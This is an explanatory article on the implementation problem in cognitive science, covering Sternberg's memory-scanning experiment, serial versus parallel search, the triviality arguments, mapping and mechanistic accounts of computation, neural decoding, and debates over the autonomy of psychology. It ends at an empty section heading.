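# The implementation problem in cognitive science: matching computational descriptions of the mind to neural mechanisms

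## What is the implementation problem in cognitive science?

Cognitive science studies how people and other animals perceive, remember, reason and act. Since the 1950s, most cognitive scientists have explained these abilities as computations, in which the mind takes in information, holds it in internal states, and transforms those states until it reaches a judgement or a movement. Psychologists arrive at these explanations largely by measuring behaviour, such as how quickly and accurately people answer questions. The brain is made up of cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals. The implementation problem is to find the neural mechanisms, if there are any, that carry out the computations psychologists posit.

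A computation here is a rule-governed mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from two numbers to their product. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for carrying out that mapping. A pupil can multiply 14 by 3 by adding 14 three times or by using the column method, which are two algorithms for the same computation. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and guides behaviour because it stands for that thing. When the pupil uses the column method, the 1 she carries in her head stands for ten, and her next step depends on it. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that the system carries out. An electronic calculator and the gears in an old adding machine both implement multiplication, though they have almost no parts in common. Many authors call this relation "realization".

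### Marr's three levels

These notions are usually distinguished using a framework that David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, published in 1982. As van Bree (2023) explains in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Marr held that understanding an information-processing system requires three kinds of description. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, including at least which outputs go with which inputs. The algorithmic level describes which representations the system uses and how it transforms them. The hardware implementation level describes the physical parts, such as molecules, cells, synapses or networks, that carry out the algorithm.

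Computer memory is an easy case because engineers designed it and know all three descriptions. Its computation is storing information for later retrieval. Its algorithm routes each request to an address, where the machine reads or overwrites a string of binary symbols. Its hardware is a silicon wafer covered in transistors, which electrical signals switch on and off. Van Bree compares it with DNA, which also stores information for later use. Cells also read DNA as a sequence of symbols according to rules, but the symbols are four chemical bases on a strand of carbon compounds. The two systems have similar computations and algorithms but completely different hardware. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the possibility that physically different mechanisms can carry out the same computation.

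The three descriptions of computer memory fit together fully, and an engineer can say which transistor holds which symbol. Psychologists studying human memory have had to start with the most abstract description and work toward the physical one.

### An example: searching short-term memory

An early experiment shows how far towards the mechanism researchers can get from behaviour alone. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) asked how people check whether an item is among those they have just memorised. Eight students each saw a series of one to six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. Two seconds after the last digit came a warning signal and then a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. "Yes" and "no" were correct equally often, and Sternberg rewarded the students for speed and accuracy.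 They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 percent of trials, so the useful measure was how long they took to respond.

Response time rose with the number of digits in memory, and it rose in a strikingly straight line. If *s* is the number of digits held in memory, the average response time was about

397 + 38*s* milliseconds,

and this line accounted for 99.4 percent of the variance in the averages. With four digits in memory, then, a student took roughly 550 milliseconds to answer, and each further digit added another 38.

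Sternberg inferred an algorithm from the line. The student forms an internal representation of the test digit and compares it with the remembered digits one after another. Each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, the slope of the line. The remaining 397 milliseconds cover steps that do not depend on the number of digits, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand. This serial search runs at 25 to 30 digits per second, about four times as fast as people can silently name digits to themselves, so it cannot be the inner rehearsal that the students reported. In another experiment, Sternberg gave people extra material to remember that had no bearing on the answer, and the line did not change. This suggests the added time is spent retrieving the digits rather than on the effort of holding them in memory.

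Sternberg also concluded that the search is exhaustive, continuing to the end of the list even after it reaches the matching digit. If the student stopped at a match, she would make all *s* comparisons on "no" trials but an average of only (*s* + 1)/2 on "yes" trials, so the line for "yes" answers would be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. The two lines had nearly the same slope, apart from unusually fast "yes" answers when there was only one digit to remember. Sternberg pointed out that an exhaustive search can be faster if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan, because the check is then made only once, at the end.

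In Marr's terms, the computation in Sternberg's experiment is deciding whether an item belongs to a set, and the candidate algorithm is serial, exhaustive comparison. Sternberg did not propose a neural mechanism for this algorithm.

### Why the times do not settle the algorithm

The alternative to a serial search is a parallel one, in which all the comparisons start at once. A parallel search would usually still take longer when there are more digits. Comparison times vary from moment to moment, and on "no" trials the answer has to wait for the slowest comparison. The more comparisons there are, the longer the slowest one tends to take.

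Sternberg saw this and dealt with one version of it. If parallel comparisons do not influence one another, adding digits delays the slowest of them by less and less. For example, if comparison times follow an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, with an average of *m*, the slowest comparison takes an average of *m* with one digit, 1.5*m* with two, about 1.83*m* with three and about 2.08*m* with four. Sternberg calculated the steepest rise in average time that any parallel process with independent comparison times could produce, and his data rose more steeply. He took this to rule out such processes.

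Sternberg's calculation did not rule out another large family of parallel models. In an early paper, *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes*, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend examined how far data can distinguish parallel systems from serial ones. Sternberg's calculation applies when each comparison runs at the same speed however many others are under way. If the comparisons share a limited capacity, each one slows down as their number grows, and the flattening curve can become a straight line.

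A parallel search can imitate a serial one exactly. Suppose a single comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, again with exponential times, and simultaneous comparisons share a fixed processing capacity equally. Two comparisons that start together each run at half speed, so each would take 76 milliseconds on average if it continued at that speed. The first to finish does so after 38 milliseconds on average. The other then receives all the capacity and needs another 38 on average, because the expected remaining time of an exponential process doesn't depend on how long it has already run. The total is 76 milliseconds. Three digits take 114 and four take 152, which gives the straight line of a serial search. The full distribution of times is also the same, provided that the serial comparisons have exponential times too. Response times from this task therefore can't distinguish the two models,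 however many are collected.

In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), Townsend looked back on the debate and complained that many psychologists still treated a straight line as a sign of serial search. Some defended the habit as the simpler assumption. He answered that simplicity is hard to measure, and that people soon accept an unchallenged convention as fact. He argued that a straight line shows only that capacity is limited somewhere. A flat line would be much better evidence, since under suitable conditions it points to parallel processing.

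Townsend thought behaviour could still help distinguish the algorithms, and his paper is mostly a list of better tests. One of them uses two experimental manipulations, each of which slows a different comparison. Suppose each alone adds 30 milliseconds. Together they should add 60 in a serial search, because the delays come one after the other, but less than 60 in an exhaustive parallel search with independent comparisons, because the delays overlap. The test works only if each manipulation affects a single comparison, which is an assumption about the process under study. Better experiments can therefore rule out some algorithms, but only with further assumptions, and psychologists still disagree about which algorithm people use in Sternberg's task.

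### Where neural evidence comes in

A serial search makes its comparisons one at a time and a parallel search makes them at overlapping times, but both can produce the same response times. An investigator who could observe the comparisons as they happen would still see the difference. This is the main reason to hope that studying the brain can settle questions that behaviour leaves open.

Investigators can observe the activity of neurons, the nerve cells that carry signals through the brain. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes or action potentials, along a fibre to other neurons, which it meets at junctions called synapses. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces in a given time, usually per second. Neuroscientists often treat a neuron as a small calculating device. *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard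 simplification, in which a neuron multiplies the firing rate of each input by the strength, or "weight", of its synapse and adds up the results. With inputs of 40 and 10 spikes per second and weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is 10. That total and the neuron's current state determine its own firing rate. When the weights change, the same inputs produce different outputs, and this is how a network of neurons can learn.

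Described in this way, the brain clearly computes something, but the description is in terms of rates and weights, while Sternberg's is in terms of digits, comparisons and a scan. Before researchers can use recordings to decide between a serial and a parallel search, they have to work out which activity represents which digit, and which change in that activity amounts to comparing two digits. Neural evidence can therefore help them choose between algorithms only after they have solved part of the implementation problem.

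### Program and hardware

For several decades, few cognitive scientists regarded the implementation problem as urgent. *The cognitive neuroscience revolution* (Boone and Piccinini, 2015) describes a division of labour that many in the field followed. Psychologists, with help from computer science, linguistics, anthropology and philosophy, studied Marr's upper two levels to specify the program, while neuroscientists studied the lowest level to find the hardware that ran it. Neither group expected to constrain the other very much.

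The model for this arrangement was the digital computer. A general-purpose computer can run a chess program and a payroll program on the same circuits. Someone who wants to know why it sacrificed a bishop should study the chess program, because circuits that run both programs cannot explain what is special about either. Many cognitive scientists assumed that the brain is a machine of this kind, and that they could therefore find out what programs it runs without studying its cells. Others thought the brain was a less flexible kind of digital computer but still concluded that psychology could proceed without neuroscience.

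Philosophers had a more general reason, based on functionalism, which became prominent in the 1970s. Functionalism holds that what makes something a memory or a pain is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. If physically different mechanisms can play the same role, then detailed knowledge of one of them, the human brain, will not reveal what memory in general is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975, "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter". Meanwhile, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the neuroscientist Eric Kandel proposed a cellular mechanism for simple forms of learning in 1976. Philosophers mostly ignored such work because they considered details of implementation irrelevant to a theory of mind.

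Under this division of labour, Sternberg's paper counts as complete, because he had inferred a program from behaviour and could leave the neurons for later. Townsend's results make the division harder to defend because they concern the program itself. Whether the search is serial or parallel is a question about the algorithm, which psychologists were supposed to be able to answer, but their main kind of evidence had left it open.

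### Two questions under one name

Discussions of implementation conflate a conceptual question with an empirical one. The conceptual question is what it takes for any physical system to implement a computation. Everyone agrees that a calculator implements multiplication and that the desk under it does not, but it is hard to state a general condition that the calculator meets and the desk fails. The empirical question is which neural mechanisms implement which psychological computations. Answering the conceptual question would establish what counts as a serial search in a brain, but not whether any brain performs one. Answering the empirical question requires at least a rough answer to the conceptual one, because otherwise no neural recording could count as evidence for or against a proposed match.

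Answering the empirical question also takes more than locating a process in the brain. In an example from van Bree, researchers may find that one brain region is active when people process speech sounds and another when they process grammar, and that disturbing either region disrupts the corresponding ability. They would then know where to look for a mechanism, but not how the neurons in those regions interact to process a sound or a sentence. Describing a circuit that could produce the right behaviour is not enough either, because that circuit might use a different algorithm from the brain's.

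On the conceptual question, some philosophers use triviality arguments to argue that almost any physical object implements almost any computation, while others look for stricter conditions that would block this result. On the empirical question, some hold that computational explanation belongs to psychology and need not be constrained by neuroscience, a view Gualtiero Piccinini calls computational chauvinism. Critics, including Boone and Piccinini, hold that psychologists and neuroscientists must explain cognition together.

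## What would it take for a brain to implement a particular computation?

A calculator implements multiplication, but a desk does not. The simplest explanation is that the calculator's physical states correspond to the steps of a multiplication. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, calls this the simple mapping account. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if its physical states can be paired with the computation's states so that whenever the computation goes from one state to the next, the system goes between the corresponding physical states.

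Philosophers usually discuss the account using finite-state automata, which are idealised machines with a fixed number of states and a rule that determines the next state. One of the simplest has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. A flashing bicycle light implements it if we map "on" to A and "off" to B.

The mathematical theory of computation describes such automata in detail, but it does not specify which physical objects implement them. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, compares it with number theory, which cannot be used to count the clouds in the sky until someone decides what counts as a cloud. The simple mapping account is meant to supply the missing condition. According to Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, the account is attractive because it makes computation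 objective, since whether a suitable pairing exists does not depend on who is looking. Cognitive scientists need this objectivity to explain minds by computations, because if a brain computed only because someone interpreted it that way, the explanation would presuppose a mind.

### The triviality arguments

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that far too many things meet this condition. Suppose someone looks at a wall clock once a minute from 12:00 to 12:03, and the hands are in a different position each time. The table pairs these positions with the states of two automata, one that alternates between A and B and another that goes from A to B and stays there.

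| Time | Position of the hands | Alternating automaton | Automaton that stops at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1 | A | A |
| 12:01 | 2 | B | B |
| 12:02 | 3 | A | B |
| 12:03 | 4 | B | B |

In the third column, "position 1 or position 3" counts as a single physical state that corresponds to A, and "position 2 or position 4" counts as one that corresponds to B. The clock then moves from the A state to the B state and back, as the alternating automaton does. In the last column, position 1 alone corresponds to A and the other three correspond to B, and the clock's transitions match those of the other automaton. The clock therefore implements both automata over those minutes.

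The pairing succeeds because no position comes up twice. One can write out any run of the automaton and pair each position with the state on the same line without giving any position two labels. The bicycle light does repeat its states. They go on, off, on, off, so matching them to A, B, B, B would pair "on" with both A and B.

Putnam argued in 1988 that a rock can serve as a clock because its atoms vibrate and outside influences such as gravity keep changing, so its exact microscopic state never recurs. He concluded that every ordinary physical system that interacts with its surroundings implements every finite-state automaton, at least if the automaton has no inputs or outputs. Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements must have the same structure as the program. He gave no proof, but Shagrir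 (2022) reports in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that the philosopher Jack Copeland later supplied one and took it as a reason to reject such a loose notion of implementation.

Sprevak points out that engineers use groupings like "position 1 or position 3" when they describe ordinary computers, since electrical signals in quite different components can count as one computational state. If we rejected such groupings on the grounds that they aren't genuine physical states, we would rule out real computers along with the rock.

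If these arguments work, looking for implementations is pointless. The brain of a student in Sternberg's memory experiment would implement both a serial search and a parallel search, and so would the lever she pulls. No experiment could show which search her brain uses. Searle concluded that people assign computations to objects rather than discover them there, and that the claim that the brain is a computer therefore has no clear meaning.

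Schweizer accepts much of this. He holds that describing something as a computer is a human convention, very useful for predicting what a desktop machine will do and nearly useless for a stone. He thinks a sensible computational theory of the mind is compatible with this. But on his view there is no deep fact about which algorithm a brain runs, although psychologists hoped to find one. Most philosophers in the debate have instead tried to give a stricter definition of implementation.

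### Chalmers's constraints

The philosopher David Chalmers first required that a system's transitions be reliable and include those it would have made from states it never reached. An adding machine, for example, has to be able to give the right answer to sums that nobody enters. Putnam's pairing covers only the states that the rock actually went through. It is also fragile, since one extra photon might have sent the rock into a state with no label.

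Chalmers himself found that this does not go far enough, although it seems to rule out the rock. A clock is already reliable, and we can add a dial to it, meaning any part that stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose an automaton has four states, in which A alternates with B, and C alternates with D. If it starts in A, it never reaches C or D. We can pair the clock's successive positions with A and B when the dial is at 1, and with C and D when the dial is at 2. The dial is actually at 1, but the system would have gone through C and D if it had been at 2. The pairing therefore covers every transition, including those that never occurred. Clocks and dials are also easy to find, and Sprevak notes that one could put a wristwatch inside the rock.

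Another option is to require particular inputs and outputs. A word processor has to respond to key presses and produce text, which a wall can't do. But this constrains only the system's external behaviour. Any system with the right behaviour, a dial and some record of past inputs would still implement every automaton with that behaviour. The serial and parallel searches give the same answers, so a brain that implemented one would again implement the other.

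Chalmers's main proposal was to replace the automaton's single internal state with a list of sub-states, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. In a memory search, separate parts might hold each remembered digit, the test digit, and the result of the current comparison. A change in one part must affect the others as the rules of the computation require. For example, if the part that holds a 7 had held a 3, comparing it with a test digit of 7 would have produced a mismatch. Few objects have enough organised causal structure to meet these conditions for a complex computation.

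A rock may still implement some very simple automaton, such as one with a single state. Shagrir argues that this is harmless. Everything has mass, but how much mass a thing has is still an objective question. Similarly, everything might implement some computation, but a brain and a rock could still implement different ones.

The weak point is the word "separate". Sprevak shows that without it the lists achieve nothing, because one can turn any list into a single number. Use the entries as powers of successive primes, and the list [2, 1, 3] becomes

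2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1,500.

Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so 1,500 contains the same information as the list. An automaton with lists for states is therefore an ordinary automaton in a different notation, and Putnam's pairing works on it too.

Chalmers suggested that separate parts are parts in different places. Sprevak objects that real machines can break this rule, for instance by carrying several signals through the same space at different frequencies, as radio does. The rule also fails to exclude rocks, because one can divide a rock into neighbouring regions, apply Putnam's construction to each, and treat whatever crosses the borders as inputs and outputs. Others have proposed that the physical states grouped under one label must resemble one another, or must already form a group in an established theory such as circuit theory.

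Schweizer argues against the causal requirement. Someone can carry out a program with pencil and paper, drawing the state of the machine at each step. No drawing causes the next one, yet Schweizer thinks the page plainly contains the computation. The obvious reply is that the person drawing is part of the system, and that she would have drawn something else if the previous drawing had been different. Schweizer doubts that the causal processes inside her match the program's structure, but each drawing depends on the last in the way Chalmers's account requires.

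The problem about separate parts is less serious for a neuroscientist than for a philosopher who wants a general definition. Anatomists identified neurons and synapses without any computation in mind, so a researcher who pairs sub-states with populations of neurons isn't free to divide the brain in whatever way makes the pairing succeed.

### Mechanisms whose function is to compute

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account also requires that computing be part of what the system is for. Biologists distinguish what a heart is for, pumping blood, from other things it does, such as making a noise. A rock isn't for anything in this sense, so it computes nothing, however its physical states can be paired with computational ones.

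Piccinini thinks computation doesn't require representation, so he must then explain what sort of function computing is without appealing to it. On his account, as Maley describes it, a computing mechanism's function is to process medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is a physical variable that the mechanism changes, such as a voltage. A rule is any mapping from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs. Vehicles are medium-independent if the rule depends only on certain differences between them, not on their other physical properties. For example, a logic gate responds to whether a voltage is high or low, and a machine made of different materials could follow the same rule. Burning methane is not medium-independent, because it requires a particular substance. Piccinini counts neural firing as computation because it depends on the rate and timing of the spikes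 rather than their other physical properties, though he allows that it may be a distinct kind of computation, neither digital nor analog.

Maley's objection uses an ordinary door lock. A key lifts a row of pins, and the lock turns only if every pin is at the right height. The input is a series of heights along the key, the internal state is the setting of the pins, and the output is that the lock opens or stays shut. The key can be brass or steel because the rule depends only on the heights. The lock's function is also to process these heights. The lock therefore meets every condition in Piccinini's account, and Maley argues that lawn sprinklers and torque wrenches do too. Piccinini wants his account to exclude things that don't compute, but if Maley is right, it includes many of them.

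Piccinini could avoid this by counting a rule as medium-independent only if someone has defined it without mentioning anything physical. That works for digital computers, whose designers start from abstract rules. But nobody designed the brain or defined its rules, so neuroscientists have to work them out from voltages and chemicals. Maley concludes that Piccinini's account must either count the lock as a computer or deny that the brain is one.

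One could accept that locks compute. Maley himself notes that a lock can be described as testing whether a series of heights belongs to a certain set, which is the same kind of task Sternberg gave his students. This would make "the brain computes" a less striking claim, but it would hardly affect the search for particular implementations, since a lock and a brain would still implement very different computations.

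Piccinini has since returned to mappings in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), where he and Anderson propose a "robust" mapping account. It requires physical states to carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the computational states they are paired with. This appears to exclude the clock, because its states carry information that the alternating automaton's do not. Someone who knows that the hands are at 12:02 can tell whether the run is at its first step or its third, but someone who knows only that the automaton is in state A can't. The bicycle light meets the requirement, because "on" reveals no more about the run than A does.

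This approach is attractive because it blocks the endless supply of fresh states that the trick relies on, without mentioning purposes or meanings. It is less clear how far it helps with brains, for which Anderson and Piccinini fall back on the mechanistic account. In *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out*, Miłkowski, who favours mechanistic accounts, is also unconvinced that medium-independent properties deserve the special role that Anderson and Piccinini give them.

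### One device, two computations

Shagrir argues that even if some combination of these constraints excludes every rock, wall and clock, a well-behaved electronic device can still implement two computations at once. His device has two inputs and one output, each with a high (H, 7 to 10 volts), medium (M, 4 to 6 volts) or low (L, 0 to 3 volts) voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

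To use the device as a logic gate, an engineer has to decide which voltages count as 1 and which as 0. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. The table shows the results when only H counts as 1 and when both H and M do. The order of the inputs makes no difference.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Only H is 1 | H and M are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
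| H, H | H | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, M | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, L | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| M, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, L | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| L, L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the truth table of an AND gate, and the fourth is that of an OR gate. Each grouping puts neighbouring voltages together, stays the same over time, and holds for every input the device could receive, so neither is contrived. Larger machines can have the same ambiguity. Shagrir combines this device with a similar one to make a circuit that adds two binary digits under one grouping and consists of two OR gates under the other.

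Shagrir argues that which of these computations matters when the circuit is at work depends on what the voltages represent, since the voltages themselves are the same in both cases. Suppose the device is part of a sensor that sorts fruit. If L and M both stand for apples and H stands for oranges, the device computes AND. If L stands for apples and both M and H stand for oranges, it computes OR. Replacing fruit with colours would not change the computation as long as the voltages were grouped in the same way. Content therefore helps to fix the computation by determining which physical states count as the same.

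Defenders of the mechanistic account have two main replies. The first, from Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, is that the device performs a single computation, the one with three values, and that people add the descriptions AND and OR for their own purposes. Shagrir answers that this makes it too hard for two systems to count as performing the same computation. A device with only two voltage levels could replace this one as the AND gate in an adding machine without changing how the machine adds, yet on this view the two devices compute different things. The problem would be worse for brains, since no two have exactly the same neurons. Dewhurst concedes that the problem is serious.

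Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside the device determines which computation it performs, but denies that it has to be content. If the output goes to a motor that moves an arm only when the voltage is high, then medium and low voltages have the same effect, and the device is working as an AND gate. Shagrir replies that the arm might move a little when the voltage is medium. Someone must then decide whether to group a small movement with a large one or with none, which is the same problem as deciding how to group the voltages.

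Piccinini's reply is enough for many real circuits, where the next component has a threshold that groups the voltages. Where the effects are graded, Shagrir is right that they don't determine how to group the voltages, but he then needs to explain what gives a voltage its content. If its content comes from its effects on the rest of the system, his view is similar to Piccinini's. On either view, a scientist who studied only this device could not tell whether it was serving as an AND gate or an OR gate. She would have to find out what its inputs came from and what its output was used for.

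### Evidence in the laboratory

Neuroscientists can study implementation before philosophers agree on a definition of it. A good case that some neurons implement a computation combines three kinds of evidence: that investigators can decode the computation's variables from the neurons' activity, that changing this activity changes behaviour as the computational model predicts, and that the neurons' connections could carry out the computation.

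Researchers use decoding to pair neural states with computational states. They record many neurons while an animal or a person performs a task, and fit a statistical procedure, called a decoder, that estimates some variable from the firing rates, such as which digit a person is remembering. They then test the decoder on trials they did not use for fitting, because a flexible enough decoder can fit almost any set of recordings after the fact. Putnam could similarly label the states of a rock once he knew the sequence of states it had gone through, but labels invented for one run give no reason to expect that they will fit the next.

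Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about a variable, but the brain may make no use of that information. Consider two neurons that respond to two digits:

| Digit | Neuron 1 (spikes per second) | Neuron 2 (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 30 |

A decoder that subtracts one firing rate from the other identifies the digit every time. But if both neurons send their signals only to a third, through synapses with a weight of 0.5, the third neuron receives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 for the digit 3 and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 for the digit 7. Its input is the same in both cases, so the rest of this brain cannot use the difference between the digits, even though an investigator can decode it from the first two neurons.

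Cells can also carry information that the brain has yet to process. The light-sensitive cells of the eye carry the visual information that people use to recognise a face, and a sufficiently powerful decoder could extract the person's identity from them. This would not show that the cells recognise faces, because the decoder would be doing what later stages of processing do in the brain. Investigators therefore often prefer simple decoders, such as weighted sums, which a single neuron could plausibly compute.

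To find out whether the brain uses the information, investigators have to intervene. They can drive neurons with a small electric current, or make them sensitive to light and switch them on and off with a laser. The intervention has to change behaviour in the particular way the computation predicts. Disrupting performance isn't enough, since damage to a power supply also stops a calculator. Suppose a student in Sternberg's experiment is remembering 2, 5, 7 and 9, and an experimenter could erase only the activity that stands for the 7. She should now answer "no" when the test digit is 7, and respond about 38 milliseconds sooner to any other digit because she has one less comparison to make. In the example of the two neurons, by contrast, swapping their firing rates would change nothing. Causal abstraction formalizes this kind of test.

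An intervention can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the proposed computation. A current, for example, may spread to neighbouring fibres or force the neurons into a pattern that never occurs naturally. This is one reason to examine the wiring as well. A claim that certain neurons compare two digits can be true only if signals about both digits reach those neurons and the result reaches whatever controls the response.

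A diagram of the connections isn't sufficient by itself either. A simplified neuron might receive two inputs, each 0 or 1, through synapses with a weight of 1, and fire when their sum exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5, the neuron fires only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate, but if the threshold is 0.5, it fires when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. The connections are the same in both cases, and only measurements of the neuron's responses would distinguish them.

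Deciding between a serial and a parallel search would take all of this evidence. Erasing one digit doesn't distinguish them, because a parallel search with limited capacity would speed up by the same amount. Investigators would need to decode the comparisons with enough time resolution to see whether one ends before the next begins. They would also look for differences in wiring, since a serial search needs only one comparison circuit and something to send it the remembered digits in turn, whereas a parallel search needs circuits that can compare several digits at once.

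## What is computational chauvinism, and why have philosophers defended it?

Piccinini, a critic of the view, introduced the label "computational chauvinism" in 2006. Kaplan (2011) adopted it in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, while arguing that computational models explain only to the extent that they describe mechanisms. Philosophers who hold the view don't use the label for themselves and usually say they are defending the autonomy of psychology.

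Kaplan separated three claims within the view. The autonomy claim is that psychologists can find and judge computational explanations without evidence about neural mechanisms. The ownership claim is that computational notions belong only to psychology, so neuroscientists who describe neurons as computing are borrowing terms that don't apply in neuroscience. The distinct-form claim is that computational explanations are functional analyses, which explain a capacity by simpler sub-capacities without saying which physical parts have them.

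Someone can hold any one of these claims without the others. A psychologist might ignore the brain in her own work but have no objection to neuroscientists talking about computation. She might think that explaining long division by copying, multiplying and subtracting is quite unlike describing the parts of a machine, yet still want recordings that show whether a pupil's brain goes through those steps. It would be odd, but not contradictory, for her to reserve computation for psychology while insisting that every psychological computation be checked against the brain.

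The ownership claim is the easiest to assess, because neuroscientists have offered computational explanations from the start. In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published the first computational theory of the mind, which described networks of simplified neurons.

A more recent case is David Heeger's normalization model of 1992, which concerns cells in the visual cortex that respond to bars at a particular angle. A cell that prefers vertical bars responds less when the experimenter lays a horizontal bar across the vertical one. Heeger proposed that the circuit divides each cell's response, *E*, by a constant plus the total response of the local population:

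normalized response = *E* / (σ² + sum of all *E*).

Suppose the constant σ² is 10, and a vertical bar produces a response of 40 in one cell and nothing in its neighbours. The cell's normalized response is 40/(10 + 40), or 0.8. If a horizontal bar then adds 50 to the neighbours' responses, the cell's normalized response falls to 40/(10 + 40 + 50), or 0.4. Heeger and Matteo Carandini later proposed that many different circuits carry out this division, some by different biophysical means. This is a computational explanation from neuroscience, a field that chauvinists supposedly ignore, and it is not tied to one mechanism. It counts against the ownership claim but gives the distinct-form claim some support.

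### Who held which claim

Kaplan attributes the view to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) and the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's *Mental Models* (1983). Johnson-Laird most clearly held the autonomy claim. He relied on the comparison with programs and hardware to conclude that psychologists could work independently of neurophysiology.

Fodor's best-known argument, from a 1974 paper, is against reducing psychology to physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that physical states of the brain realize mental states but that mental states are not reducible to them. He thought the laws of psychology, like those of economics, would not correspond to laws of physics. People can pay with coins, banknotes, cheques or strings of shells, which have nothing interesting in common physically, so no law of physics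 will correspond to a law about money.

Zenon Pylyshyn took a more qualified view in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). He imagined a pedestrian who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone, and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what she saw and what she wants can predict that she will dial 1 again. A description of her muscles or neurons would miss what she has in common with someone who shouts for help instead. But Pylyshyn also required a good model to use the basic operations that the brain provides, so he thought the brain limits which programs can be good models of the mind. He expected psychologists to discover much about those operations from behaviour.

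None of these arguments supports the ownership claim. Neuroscientists can still describe circuits as computing even if psychologists can do without neuroscience and mental states aren't reducible to neural ones.

The autonomy claim often takes a weaker form in conversation. *classicists between wishful thinking and neuroscience*, a post on the Brains blog, recounts a discussion with a philosopher of science who agreed that the brain must implement psychologists' algorithms but suggested that it might be another fifty years before anyone needed to check. The blogger objected that psychologists can't work out the algorithms without knowing how the brain represents and processes information.

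### The argument from multiple realizability

The main philosophical argument for autonomy starts from multiple realizability. Its steps are:

1. Physically different mechanisms can carry out the same psychological state.
2. If so, no single type of neural state is present in every case of that psychological state.
3. An explanation that cites the psychological state covers all the cases, while an explanation that cites one neural mechanism covers only some of them.
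4. Neural explanations therefore cannot replace psychological ones without losing generality.
5. Psychologists therefore don't need evidence about neural mechanisms to find or judge their explanations.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, as Fodor's example of money shows. An economist can explain inflation without knowing what banknotes are made of, but a bank clerk who wants to know whether a particular note is money has to look at the paper. Psychologists are often in the clerk's position. If brains and computers can both carry out a serial search, then "serial search" is a more general notion than any neural one, but this does not tell us whether the students in Sternberg's memory experiment were searching serially. Response times left that question open. A neural recording that showed the comparisons overlapping would show that they were not, even if many other machines can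 search serially.

Steps 1 to 4 could still be right, and they would support a more modest kind of autonomy, in which psychological explanations remain useful after the neural mechanism is known. Critics have concentrated on step 1. In 1967, Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological properties have different physical realizations in different creatures. His evidence was mostly that very different animals seem to share states such as pain.

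William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that this comparison describes the mind coarsely and the brain finely, which makes one mental state appear to have two realizations. As Cao summarises the objection in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, saying that humans and octopuses both feel pain describes the mental state very coarsely. At an equally coarse grain, their brains also have a good deal in common. At a finer grain the brains differ, but so does the pain, since a human and an octopus surely don't react to injury in exactly the same way.

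This objection works well against arguments about pain, because nobody has defined pain precisely. It is less effective against arguments about computations, because the definition of a computation specifies what has to be the same. An electronic calculator and a geared adding machine compute exactly the same sums, and examining the sums more closely won't reveal a difference. But the machines differ in speed, so the objection applies again whenever a psychologist wants to explain timing too. A chip that ran Sternberg's exhaustive scan in far less than 38 milliseconds per digit would use the same algorithm as his model but would not reproduce his data.

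Cao's own objection is that what a thing does limits what it can be made of. Pylyshyn suggested in 1980 that if chips replaced your brain cells one at a time, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced, you would probably go on speaking as before. Such a chip would have to do more than produce spikes, because neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue without using synapses, and to signals from astrocytes, another kind of brain cell. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. A neuron also changes its own state as it works, which affects how it responds later. To match all of this, a chip would have to take in and release the right chemicals at the right speed, and Cao doubts that many materials could do so.

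She concludes that multiple realizability is a much worse empirical bet than Putnam supposed. She also rejects the reply that functionalism would be pointless without autonomy, arguing that autonomy depends on the facts and a theory should not assume it without evidence.

Cao's argument is strongest for whole minds. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities in restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter for them. These capacities include checking a digit against a short list and most of what psychologists model. The first step of the argument is therefore fairly safe for the narrow computations of experimental psychology but doubtful for whole minds, where Putnam and Fodor most wanted it to hold.

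### Models whose parts are not parts of the brain

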